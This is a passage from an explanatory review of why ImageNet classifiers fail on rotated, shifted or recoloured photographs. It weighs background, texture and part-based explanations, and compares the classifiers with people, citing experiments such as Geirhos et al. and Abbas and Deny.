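A linear rearrangement of the first layer's responses undoes almost all the damage, so that layer loses hardly anything the classifier needs. Recovery gets worse in deeper layers, as one would expect if they are specialised for upright objects. A good deal can still be recovered at the fifth layer, but some of that may be new learning, because Lenc and Vedaldi trained the extra layer that rearranges the responses on labelled photographs.

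The invariance figures suggest that the specialisation comes from training. In the first layer, about as many channels are invariant to an up-down flip as to a left-right flip. By the fifth layer, nearly all are invariant to the left-right flip, but fewer than 20% are invariant to the up-down flip. Convolution treats the two flips in the same way, so it can't have caused this difference.

### Even shifts need training

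Training matters even for shifts, the one transformation that convolution is supposed to handle. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved 1,000 random ImageNet photographs by one pixel. With ordinary crops, this changed the label 6% of the time in one published version of ResNet-50 and 14% of the time in another. When they shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background, the figures rose to 20% and 29%.

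One cause is subsampling. To save computation, many layers keep only every second position. Suppose a detector's responses are (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the layer keeps the first, third and fifth, which gives (0, 1, 0). If the object moves one pixel, the responses become (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and the layer keeps (0, 0, 0), so the average of the kept responses falls from 1/3 to 0. InceptionResNetV2, a large convolutional network, subsamples by a factor of 60 in each direction by its last layers, so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

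Blurring the responses before subsampling would solve this in a linear network, but the rectifier can bring the problem back. In Azulay and Weiss's example, two signals one pixel apart become (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0) after blurring and subsampling. Both add up to 8, but if the next step passes on only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6.

Some networks also have final layers with separate weights for each position. When Alabau-Bosque and colleagues replaced those layers in VGG-16 with an average over positions, the average relative loss of accuracy from shifting the images fell from 9% to 5%. They traced the remaining sensitivity to subsampling.

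Networks learn much of their tolerance to shifts in an object's position. In *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Biscione and Bowers (2020) took a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and taught it to recognise small pictures, such as handwritten characters and items of clothing, always placed at the left edge of a black canvas. It then recognised them anywhere on the canvas, while a VGG-16 without the ImageNet training recognised them only where it had seen them. Biscione and Bowers suggest that the random crops used in ImageNet training, which show the same object in different places, taught the first network to ignore position.

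The network's learned tolerance of small shifts is weaker for photographs unlike those in its training set. Azulay and Weiss measured how typical each photograph was by comparing ResNet-50's internal responses to it with those to its ten closest matches in the training set. One-pixel shifts hardly ever changed the label of the most typical photographs, but they changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time. The training photographs are a narrow sample because photographers tend to frame their subjects alike. For example, almost every picture in the Tibetan terrier class is a centred close-up of the dog's face.

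### Upright photographs

Azulay and Weiss measured only the position and size of objects, but their argument extends to rotation. People usually hold a camera upright, and most things they photograph stand on the ground. Standard training adds left-right mirrored copies of the photographs but no upside-down ones. A network can therefore reach high accuracy on its training photographs without learning to recognise an upside-down car.

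Two studies rotated the training photographs to test their influence. In *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set statistics*, Henderson and Serences (2021) trained twelve VGG-16 networks on ImageNet photographs, four with the photographs upright, four with them rotated by 22.5 degrees and four with them rotated by 45 degrees. They showed the networks only a central disc of each photograph, so that its straight borders gave no clue to the rotation, and left out the usual mirrored copies. They then measured how finely each layer distinguished edges at slightly different angles. For each unit, they squared the slope of its response as the angle changed and divided the result by the variance of the response, then added these values over the layer.

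Networks trained on upright photographs performed best near horizontal and vertical, the most common edge directions in those photographs. In the other trained networks, the best angles changed with the training set. Untrained networks showed only a weak preference for horizontal and vertical, and only in their later layers.

In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found a less complete change. Their networks trained on photographs turned by 45 degrees became more sensitive to diagonals but kept some of their extra sensitivity to horizontal and vertical. They traced part of this remaining sensitivity to pooling, which combines neighbouring responses on a square grid. Both studies help explain why diagonal turns are the hardest for convolutional networks. They explain little about upside-down photographs, because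 a half turn doesn't change edge directions.

Colour gives a cleaner test, because the square grid has no obvious connection with hue. Benjamin and colleagues found that ResNet-18 was most sensitive to hue changes near the hues common in ImageNet. When they shifted all the training hues by a quarter of the colour wheel, the network's sensitivity shifted too. A hue shift at test time can therefore move an object's colours into a range where the network distinguishes them less well, although the study didn't measure how many labels this changes.

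### Position codes in vision transformers

Vision transformers, which have little convolution, also depend on training for their tolerance. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, note that nothing in the design of these models explicitly favours equivariance, and take the models' success as a sign that training data and augmentation may matter a good deal.

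ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 by 224 pixel picture into 196 squares. It multiplies the pixels $x_p$ of the square at position $p$ by a matrix $E$ and adds a position code $e_p$, a list of learned numbers that identifies the position:

$$z_p = E x_p + e_p$$

The later layers compare these vectors with one another, and only the position codes carry information about their order. Without those codes, shuffling the squares would not change the label.

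After a half turn, position $p$ holds the upside-down contents of the opposite square, $\bar p$. If $R$ turns the pixels within a square, the new vector is

$$z'_p = E R\, x_{\bar p} + e_p$$

After a half turn, the contents of each square are upside down and carry the position code of the wrong place. A car's wheels, for example, now have codes from the top of the picture. This is equivalent to turning the patterns in $E$ and reversing the order of the position codes, while leaving every later layer unchanged. One could separate the two effects by turning each square in place, or by moving the squares without turning them. A quarter turn works in the same way, but at other angles the grid also cuts the object into different pieces.

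To handle rotated images, a convolutional network would need its detectors turned in every layer, while a vision transformer would need changes in only two places. Maheshwari's tests showed that the transformer is still no more tolerant of rotation than ResNet-50. This is because the transformer's later layers have also learned from upright photographs.

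## Do the errors show reliance on background, texture and parts?

A wrong label alone is weak evidence of which cues a classifier used. When a turned or tinted object gets the label of something with the same colour, setting or part, as when a classifier labels a turned fire truck "fireboat", the classifier may have used that shared feature. Experiments that change one cue and leave the others alone give better evidence of whether it did.

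### A story for every wrong label

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues offer many explanations of this kind in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They searched tens of thousands of candidates and collected 7,500 clear photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong. They suggest that classifiers associate snow with shovels, wood with nails, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. These explanations are plausible, but the collection contains only misclassified photographs, so it can't show how often snow appears in a photograph without producing the label "shovel".

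One of their own examples is hard to explain by reliance on background. Classifiers labelled different pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. If they had relied on the water, one would expect the labels to be roughly the same and related to water.

With 1,000 classes, almost any wrong label shares something with the object. If a classifier labels a school bus a taxi, the error could be explained by the yellow paint. A garbage truck label could be explained by the boxy body, and a punching bag label by a resemblance to a hanging cylinder. The median object in Alcorn and colleagues' random poses received 240 different confident wrong labels, and one could probably invent a reason for most of them.

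A proper test picks the cue first and then changes it. Suppose the claim is that background $b$ pushes a classifier $F$ towards label $L$. The test puts many objects $o$ in front of $b$ and in front of a replacement $b'$, and compares how often the label appears:

$$E = P\big(F(o, b) = L\big) - P\big(F(o, b') = L\big)$$

If $E$ is near zero, the background doesn't cause the label, however well the two seem to go together.

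### Swapping the background

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) tested how much classifiers rely on background. It grouped several hundred ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, with 450 test photographs each. A program cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another photograph, either of the same class or of a random class. Both versions contain the same cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background. Another version removed the object and covered the gap with strips of the background.

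The table gives accuracy in per cent for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and one trained only on the nine broad classes.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Object on a background of its own class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background of a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background only | 17.8 | 43.6 |

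Pasting lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy by about 14 points, and the misleading background lowered it by another 6. Across the five ImageNet-trained networks, the effect of the background ranged from 6 to 14 points and was largest for the least accurate network. When shown only the background, these networks scored between 12% and 21%, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine classes. So ImageNet classifiers use backgrounds, but the object matters far more.

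Networks trained on the nine classes relied on backgrounds much more, and Xiao and colleagues could not find out why. Having finer classes or more photographs explained only a little of the difference. This matters because their often-quoted figure, that about 35% of the pictures need the background for a correct answer, comes from a network trained on nine classes. The figure also counts every picture that the network classified correctly when whole and incorrectly after pasting, so some of the 35% must be due to the pasting itself.

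Another well-known figure is that 87.5% of the cut-out objects can be "fooled" by a background, meaning that at least one of the available backgrounds made the classifier answer with the background's class. This is a worst-case measure, like the worst of 775 rotations and shifts. Single backgrounds were much less effective. The most misleading insect background made a nine-class network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects, and most insect backgrounds misled it much less often.

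*ImageNet-Hard* (2023) covered either the object or the background in ImageNet photographs and showed classifiers the rest at many different zooms. A picture counted as solved if the best zoom gave the right label. The background alone was enough for 45% of the pictures. A vision transformer solved 95.5% with the object alone and 98.75% with the whole photograph, so only about 3% of the pictures needed the background. These figures are compatible because a background can be enough for a correct answer without being needed for it. Taking the best of many zooms overstates how useful the object and the background each are at a single zoom.

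*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) guards against two weaknesses of such tests. It covers 40 ImageNet classifiers from different design families, sorted into 20 pairs of similar accuracy, with each pair split between two halves by coin flip. The study uses one half to choose the most harmful pairing of objects and backgrounds and the other half to test it, so the choice can't be fitted to the classifiers that test it. To control for pasting, the study excludes any classifier whose number of correct answers on 800 check images differs by more than 8 from its number on the 800 originals. As the title states, a harmful pairing carries over to other classifiers, so at least some background effects are shared and not quirks of one network.

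### An elephant's skin on a cat

Texture is the other common explanation. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to give objects the surface of something else. Their best-known picture is a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with a confidence of 0.64, and none of its top three labels was a kind of cat.

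The experiment used 1,280 pictures from 16 everyday categories, each showing the shape of one object repainted with the texture of another. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds. When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time, VGG-16 82.8% and AlexNet 57.1%. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither, which were common because the repainting made many pictures hard for both people and networks to recognise.

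The preference for texture depends on the training images and isn't built into the network's design. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same kind of ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, its share of shape choices rose from 22% to 81%. Texture no longer predicted the label in the repainted photographs, so the network had to learn other features.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the measure. The repainted pictures carry over colour and pieces of outline along with the texture, so the measure counts these as texture too. The texture also fills the whole frame, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the 16 categories, which may have steered them towards shape. Their more basic objection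 is that knowing which of two conflicting cues a network follows doesn't show how much it needs either cue in an ordinary photograph.

They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the tiles. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up parts such as heads and wheels. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. The test used 800 pictures and 20 people, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. The table shows the published results as a share of accuracy on unaltered pictures.

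| | Smoothed texture | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | – | – | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a 2023 convolutional network | – | – | 65% |
| People | – | – | 76% |

By this measure, the basic ResNet-50 depends most on local shape, meaning the form of parts, and much less on texture. But the smoothing only weakens texture. In a check with almost the same settings, the filter left about half of the fine variation that Burgert and colleagues use to measure texture, so a network that relied on texture could still have done fairly well. The pictures were also mostly those on which a ResNet-50 was most confident, so they may have contained more cues than the network needed. The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because a network can follow texture when texture and outline disagree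 and still lose most of its accuracy when familiar parts are cut up.

A texture attack by Bhattad and colleagues adds texture from another picture to a photograph until the classifier gives a chosen wrong label. It succeeded on about 98% of photographs with ResNet-50, but this doesn't clearly support the texture account, because the program also adjusts the pixels directly to produce the chosen label. In one example, the classifier labelled a photograph of a lighthouse "nautilus" even when the added texture came from a randomly chosen picture, so nautilus texture can't have been necessary.

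### Patches without positions

How far could a classifier get without looking at overall shape at all? Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built one to find out. Their BagNets are modified versions of ResNet-50 that look at small square patches separately, score each patch for every class, and average the scores. If $h(x_p)$ is the list of features the network computes from the patch at position $p$, and there are $P$ patches, the score for class $k$ is

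$$z_k = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} w_k \cdot h(x_p)$$

The sum doesn't depend on where the patches are. A picture with five loose wheels would score higher for "bicycle" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

A BagNet classifies a picture from small patches, ignoring where they are. On pictures 224 pixels wide, it reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5% with 17-by-17-pixel patches, about the same as AlexNet, and 87.6% with 33-by-33-pixel patches, compared with roughly 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. So ImageNet's labels can largely be predicted from small details, regardless of their arrangement.

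A BagNet adds up the scores of individual patches, so one can see exactly which patches produced its answer. It recognised tench, a fish, largely by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers like to be photographed holding their catch. It mistook a meat cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because of the rounded green edges of sliced cucumber, and a miniskirt for a book jacket because of lettering in the picture. In other photographs it mostly ignored the background, including the forest around a deer.

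These explanations are certain for BagNets. Whether they also apply to ordinary networks depends on how much those networks work like BagNets. Brendel and Bethge tested this by masking patches spread over a picture, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the effects of masking single patches add up exactly to the effect of masking them all. In VGG-16, they nearly added up when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks combined distant parts more. When pictures were scrambled into texture, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled pictures much harder.

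The tile-shuffling results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that an ordinary ResNet-50 works just like a BagNet. The tiles of a 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, larger than the patches that a BagNet needs, yet shuffling them destroyed most of the basic ResNet-50's accuracy. Some of that loss must come from the artificial edges between tiles and from parts that the grid cuts in two.

### Confident answers from a tenth of the pixels

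Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, went further and asked how few pixels a network needs. Their method starts from a whole picture and masks pixels in batches, beginning with those whose removal should reduce the network's confidence least. It looks for a small set of pixels $S$ such that

$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$$

where $x_S$ is the picture with everything outside $S$ replaced by an average colour, $f_c$ is the confidence in class $c$, and $\tau$ is a threshold.

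Inception-v3 needed on average 9.14% of an ImageNet photograph's pixels to classify it with a confidence of at least 0.9. These pixels were often near the borders and away from the object. For a pizza they followed the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that the network assigns a class with high confidence based on pixels that look meaningless to people.

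This result supports only limited conclusions. At Inception-v3's usual input size, 9.14% of the pixels is about 8,200, as many as in a whole 90 by 90 picture. The method shows only that these pixels are sufficient. The network may rely on the pizza itself when the pizza is visible, and the plate may be a second route to the same answer. On the small CIFAR-10 pictures, the pixels that were enough for one network usually failed with another network of the same design, so the selection partly reflects quirks of the network used in the search.

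The specks do carry information, however. An Inception-v3 trained from scratch on pictures with only 10% of their pixels reached 71.4% accuracy on validation pictures reduced in the same way, close to its usual 77%. Part of this accuracy may come from how the pixels were selected, because a network that had seen the whole picture chose them, and their positions could hint at its answer. Carter and colleagues tested people only on CIFAR-10, where four participants recognised 19% of pictures with 5% of their pixels left, while the networks classified more than 90% of them correctly.

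### What the accounts predict

Background, texture and parts lead to different expectations for a turned or tinted photograph.

| If the classifier relied mainly on | Turning the whole photograph by 180° | A colour filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background | Errors, because the setting is upside down. Turning only the object should do little | Errors when the setting takes on the colours of another class's setting |
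| Texture statistics that ignore direction | No change | No change if the statistics ignore colour too |
| Small parts in any order | Errors only for parts that look different upside down | Errors for parts that have a typical colour |

The results on sparse pixels lead to no clear prediction, because different networks find different pixels sufficient.

The effect of rotation is direct evidence against the simplest texture account, in which classifiers rely only on texture statistics that don't depend on direction. Rotating an image by 180 degrees leaves those statistics unchanged, yet ResNet-101 loses at least a third of its correct answers.

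This doesn't rule out texture in a broader sense. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a pattern whose statistics are the same across a region, and such a pattern can still have an up and a down. Roof tiles overlap downwards, and light from above puts the shadow on the underside of every pebble. Programs that transfer texture usually measure it by how often pairs of detectors respond in the same place:

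$$G_{ij} = \sum_p f_i(p)\, f_j(p)$$

Here $f_i(p)$ is the response of detector $i$ at position $p$. The sum discards position, but each detector may respond differently to an upside-down pattern, so rotating the picture can change $G$. A classifier based on these statistics could therefore fail on upside-down photographs, and such failures refute only the version of the texture explanation in which texture has no direction.

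The results by class fit reasonably well with reliance on parts. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* turned ImageNet photographs by 90 degrees and compared groups of classes. Accuracy fell by 55% for vehicles, 50% for buildings, 45% for hoofed mammals and 39% for aquatic birds, but only 4% for invertebrates, which had appeared at many angles in the training photographs. Accuracy also fell little for balls and flowers, which are round, and for zebras and various fruits and vegetables, which have a distinctive texture or colour.

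But the same figures also fit the explanation that the classifiers rely on background. A car is usually photographed on a road under the sky, so turning the photograph puts the sky at the side. A close-up of a beetle on a leaf may have no visible up or down. Turning the whole photograph can't separate the two explanations, because the object and its background turn together.

### Turning the object and the background separately

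To separate them, one needs four versions of each picture: the original, one with only the object turned, one with only the background turned, and one with both turned. Suppose a network has these accuracies in per cent (the numbers are invented):

| | Background upright | Background turned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object upright | 90 | 85 |
| Object turned | 60 | 65 |

Turning only the object lowers accuracy by 30 points, and turning only the background lowers it by 5. If the two effects simply added up, turning both would lower accuracy by 35 points. It falls by only 25, so the network gains 10 points from having object and background agree. A study that rotates whole photographs measures only the 90% and 65% accuracies, so its results would be the same for a network that loses all 25 points because of the background.

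Abbas and Deny ran all four versions in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*. They placed 3D models of 17 objects, including a jeep, a park bench and a hammerhead shark, in front of suitable background photographs that contained no other ImageNet object. They tested 38 networks, rotating the object, the background or both through 360 degrees in 2-degree steps.

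Every network had trouble when the object was turned and the background stayed upright. Most of the weaker networks still did better this way than when the whole picture was turned, and turning only the background lowered their accuracy. An upright background evidently helped them somewhat. The best networks did better when the whole picture was turned. Abbas and Deny suggest that these networks make errors on a turned object in an upright scene because the two don't match. In support of this, only the best networks recognised objects in unusual poses more often when plain grey replaced the natural backgrounds.

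The Noisy Student networks, which were among the best, may instead have shown this pattern because they were trained on rotated pictures, in which the background always turned with the object. But the SWAG networks showed the same pattern, and their training included only cropping and flipping. A smaller concern is that the pictures with a turned background had grey corners, which might have affected the comparison with upright backgrounds.

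The test also favours the object somewhat. In an earlier check, ResNet-50 had recognised each of the 17 object models at least 90% of the time when it was upright, and each stood in the centre of the picture. The background may well matter more in ordinary photographs with small or partly hidden objects. Even so, the test is much better evidence than any collection of wrong labels, because it changes the object and the background independently.

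### Useful clues and last resorts

Using the background can be reasonable, because it gives some information about the object. Xiao and colleagues trained networks only on backgrounds, and these networks classified about 40 to 50% of ordinary pictures from nine classes correctly. Another network, which they trained on objects with random backgrounds, scored 17 points higher than an ordinary one when the backgrounds were random, but lower on unaltered photographs, where the background would have helped.

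People also use context, especially when an object is blurred or distorted. Xiao and colleagues think classifiers rely on context more than people do, since people can recognise the object itself in most ImageNet photographs. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't measure it.

The usefulness of context also weakens the inference from wrong labels. Suppose a classifier weighs the object $o$ and the background $b$ as separate pieces of evidence for class $A$ over class $B$, and that both classes are equally common. Then

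$$\log \frac{P(A \mid o, b)}{P(B \mid o, b)} = \log \frac{P(o \mid A)}{P(o \mid B)} + \log \frac{P(b \mid A)}{P(b \mid B)}$$

Suppose the upright object contributes 5 in favour of $A$, the correct label, and the background contributes 1 in favour of $B$. The classifier answers $A$ by a margin of 4. If turning the object reduces its contribution to 0.5, the answer becomes $B$ by a margin of 0.5. This wrong label matches the background, even though the background had little effect on the earlier correct answer. Such an error may show what the classifier uses when it no longer recognises the object.

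### Which inferences hold for rotation?

Turning only the object lowers accuracy in every network that Abbas and Deny tested. Alcorn and colleagues also found many errors on a plain background, so networks can fail without an unfamiliar setting. Many weaker networks do rely on the upright background, but this explains a smaller part of the lost accuracy.

Reliance on local parts is the best-supported explanation for the rest. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when large tiles were shuffled but only 28% when smaller tiles were, which suggests that it needs intact parts more than it needs them in the right order. If so, turning a photograph upside down probably does more harm by inverting parts such as a wheel arch or a dog's face than by moving them to the other end of the picture. This extrapolates from shuffled tiles to rotated photographs. Rotating each tile in place would be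 a more direct test. Burgert and colleagues include such a change among their methods, but their comparison with people used only shuffling.

A wrong label alone is not enough to identify the cue that caused it. To show that a classifier labelled a fire truck "fireboat" because of its ladder, for example, someone would have to remove the ladder and see the label change, then add ladders to other vehicles and see "fireboat" appear.

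### Which inferences hold for colour?

A colour filter works much like a controlled experiment, because it changes colour and leaves the object, the background and their positions alone. If the predicted label changes while contrast stays about the same, the classifier's answer must have depended on colour. Greyscale lowers accuracy on ImageNet as a whole by 11 to 13 points, which roughly measures how much accuracy depends on colour. The losses are far larger for fruit and prepared dishes, where accuracy depends on colour most.

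But changing an image's colours can change a network's answer even if the network doesn't use colour to identify the class. A strong magenta overlay reduces accuracy far more than greyscale does, probably because it gives the first layer values that were rare in training. Some errors under a strong tint may therefore come from these unusual values rather than from reliance on colour. Greyscale pictures are also unusual for these networks, so even the accuracy lost under greyscale may overstate how much they rely on colour.

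A filter tints the object and the background together, just as rotation turns them together, so it can't show which one's colour mattered. The same four-way design would work here, with the tint on the object only, the background only, both or neither. Without that test, Bhattad and colleagues' explanations for the "golf cart" and "tench" labels remain guesses. The BagNet's patches for tench show fingers against green, which doesn't support the idea of a fish in a blue sea.

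## How do people perform on the same kinds of image?

People lose much less accuracy than an ordinary ImageNet classifier when a photograph is turned sideways or upside down. When the colours are removed or replaced by their opposites, people and classifiers do about equally well, at least on broad categories such as "dog" and "car". People's advantage on rotated images depends on how long they can look. After a 40-millisecond glimpse, they misidentify objects in unusual poses about as often as networks do, but with no time limit they get nearly all of them right.

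### A fifth of a second and sixteen icons

In their 2018 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues tried to give people and networks the same task. Each person sat in a dark room. In each trial, they saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, then a photograph for 200 milliseconds, then random noise for 200 milliseconds. They had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. Five stood for animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five for vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six for everyday objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard).

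The brief view and the noise, called a mask, serve to limit how much feedback in the brain can help people. Signals from the eye pass forward through a series of visual areas, and later areas also send signals back to earlier ones. The three networks in the comparison, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, only pass signals forward.

For the rotation test, five or six people each saw 1,280 greyscale photographs, a quarter of them upright and the rest turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. No one saw the same photograph twice. People did clearly better than all three networks on the turned photographs.

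Geirhos and colleagues trained another set of networks, all ResNet-50s, from scratch on the 16 categories, and these provide the exact figures for a quarter turn. The table shows accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 6.25.

| | Greyscale, upright | Greyscale, turned by 90° |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 86.6 | 78.5 |
| Network trained on colour photographs | 87.8 | 36.5 |
| Network trained on greyscale photographs | 95.6 | 43.3 |
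| Network trained on greyscale photographs at all four angles | 90.5 | 89.0 |

Rotating the images by a quarter turn lowered people's scores by about 8 percentage points and the score of the network trained on colour photographs by 51. The figure for people is approximate because their score on upright images comes from a separate experiment with only three observers.

The network's drop is also larger than one would expect from a standard ImageNet classifier. The ordinary ResNet-50 in Maheshwari's tests lost 26 points on a quarter turn with all 1,000 classes. The network here was trained on only about a fifth as many photographs, and its test images were missing colour as well as rotated. The 42-point gap between it and the people therefore probably overstates the usual difference.

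The pretrained networks had another advantage, because the test photographs came from ImageNet's training set. ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet had already learned from the upright colour versions, but they still did worse than people when those photographs were rotated.

### Adding up the fine classes

The scoring may have put the three pretrained networks at a disadvantage, because adding up the softmax values within each of the 16 categories favours categories with many fine classes. Suppose a network gives each of 100 dog breeds a probability of 0.002 and each of two kinds of clock 0.08. The dogs add up to 0.20 and the clocks to 0.16, so the network's answer counts as "dog", even though it gave each kind of clock 40 times the probability of any single breed.

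Averaging corrects for this. If category $c$ contains $n_c$ fine classes with probabilities $p_k$, its score becomes

$$s_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{k \in c} p_k$$

In the example, dog now scores 0.002 and clock 0.08. The correction makes sense because all 16 categories were equally common in the test, while dogs made up more than a tenth of the classes in training. Geirhos and colleagues found that ResNet-152 answered almost only "dog" or "bird" for photographs scrambled in one way, and the adding up may partly explain this. They report that the numbers of training photographs don't fully explain such preferences. People, by contrast, spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories.

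The scoring cannot account for the 42-point gap in the table, since those networks had only 16 outputs and nothing to add up.

### Missing and opposite colours

Greyscale lowered accuracy slightly more for the three pretrained networks than for people, as the 2017 version of the study had reported, but Geirhos and colleagues judged the two performances similar.

They also tested false colours, in a way that avoids the brightness changes of a hue shift. They converted each photograph to a colour system with one channel $L$ for luminance and two channels $c_1$ and $c_2$ for colour differences, and reversed only the last two:

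$$(L,\; c_1,\; c_2) \;\to\; (L,\; -c_1,\; -c_2)$$

Reds become greenish, blues become yellowish, and every pixel keeps its luminance. To show these changes accurately on screen, the experimenters measured the light the screen gave off and calculated how strongly it would excite the three kinds of colour-sensitive cells in the human eye. Six people each classified 1,120 photographs, half of them in true colours. Again, people and networks performed similarly.

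The opponent-colour experiment supports the claim that neither people nor networks need the right colours to tell apart broad categories such as trucks and bears. This seems to conflict with the large drops in accuracy under strong tints, such as ResNet-50's 37-point drop under a magenta overlay. But opponent colours, unlike an overlay, keep the full range of colours and the same pattern of light and dark. The experiment's 16 categories also seldom depend on colour.

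### Training on the distortion itself

The network in the last row of the earlier table scored higher than people on rotated photographs. It had trained on photographs at the same four angles as in the test, and a quarter turn lowered its score by only 1.5 points. The ResNet-50 design can therefore handle these rotations if the training photographs include them. But on upright photographs, this network scored 5 points lower than the one trained only on upright greyscale pictures.

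The network's improvement did not carry over to other changes. On photographs with 5% of their normal contrast, it scored 10%, while people scored 48%. Across their experiments, Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained on one distortion usually outperformed people on that distortion, but often did no better than before on the others and sometimes did worse.

The clearest case involved salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to people, yet a network trained on either one did hardly better than guessing on the other. Networks trained on eight kinds of picture at once, including rotated ones, still scored only 11% to 14% on the one kind of noise left out of their training. They scored about 80% on quarter turns, slightly higher than the people tested.

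These results make the rotation comparison look less like a test of general ability, because people have seen objects at many angles all their lives, whereas sideways photographs were new to the networks that failed. Noise is a better test of how well a viewer handles unfamiliar images, because people rarely see pictures covered in random specks. The only noise people were tested on was uniform noise, and they did clearly better on it than the three pretrained networks.

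### Fifty-two models in 2021

The same laboratory later repeated the experiments with many more networks. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. Twelve of the sets, including greyscale, opponent colours and rotation, came from the 2018 study. Four people took the rotation test and four took the opponent-colours test.

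Averaged over all 17 sets, a large vision transformer trained on 14 million photographs was more accurate than the people, and Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained with 300 million extra photographs, beat them by a wide margin. Noisy Student's average accuracy was 83%, compared with 56% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues count rotation and opponent colours among the 12 sets on which models exceeded human accuracy. Noisy Student's training included rotated pictures, which makes the rotation result less surprising.

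Some of the 52 models were trained to withstand adversarial pixel noise, and rotating the image by 90 degrees lowered their accuracy by 50%. Stronger training against this noise tended to make a model more vulnerable to other changes to the image.

Equal accuracy doesn't mean that people and networks fail on the same pictures. In 2018 each person had seen a different selection, so nobody could check. In 2021 everyone in a test saw the same pictures, which allowed Geirhos and colleagues to compute error consistency. If viewers $i$ and $j$ are right on shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the pictures, and their errors are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on a share

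$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i\, p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

Error consistency compares this with the share actually observed, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

An error consistency of 0 means a person and a network agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures. Suppose the person is right on 80% of the pictures and the network on 60%. By chance they would agree on 0.48 + 0.08 = 56%. If they actually agree on 67%, the error consistency is 0.11 / 0.44 = 0.25.

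An ordinary ResNet-50 had an average error consistency with people of 0.21 across the 17 sets. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, had the highest value, 0.28. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, reached 0.17. People agreed with one another considerably more than any model agreed with them. Most networks agreed closely with other networks, even those of quite different designs.

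The more accurate models also made more human-like errors on some image sets, such as sketches and silhouettes, but not on rotated or opponent-colour images. A network can therefore match people's accuracy on rotated photographs while getting different photographs wrong. The measure of error similarity ignores which wrong label each viewer chose, so a person and a network counted as agreeing on an image may have made unrelated mistakes.

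### Unusual poses and more time to look

People in these experiments had 200 milliseconds to view each image, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might have done better with longer. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, varied the viewing time. They used 3D models of 51 objects from ImageNet classes, including a canoe, a corkscrew and a crib, and rotated the objects themselves rather than a flat picture. The objects had no background, so people could identify them only by shape and surface.

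They excluded objects without a clear upright position, such as pens, and objects that look the same from every side, such as balls. They then rendered each object in 180 random poses and ran the pictures through the same kind of Noisy Student network that had done so well in 2021. For each object they picked the upright picture, one turned picture that the network labelled correctly and one that it labelled incorrectly. They dropped six objects that the network labelled correctly in every pose, which left 147 pictures.

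Each trial offered two labels, one right and one wrong, so guessing would score 50%. For the pictures that Noisy Student had misclassified, the wrong label was the one the network had given. For the others, the wrong label was usually the one the network had ranked second.

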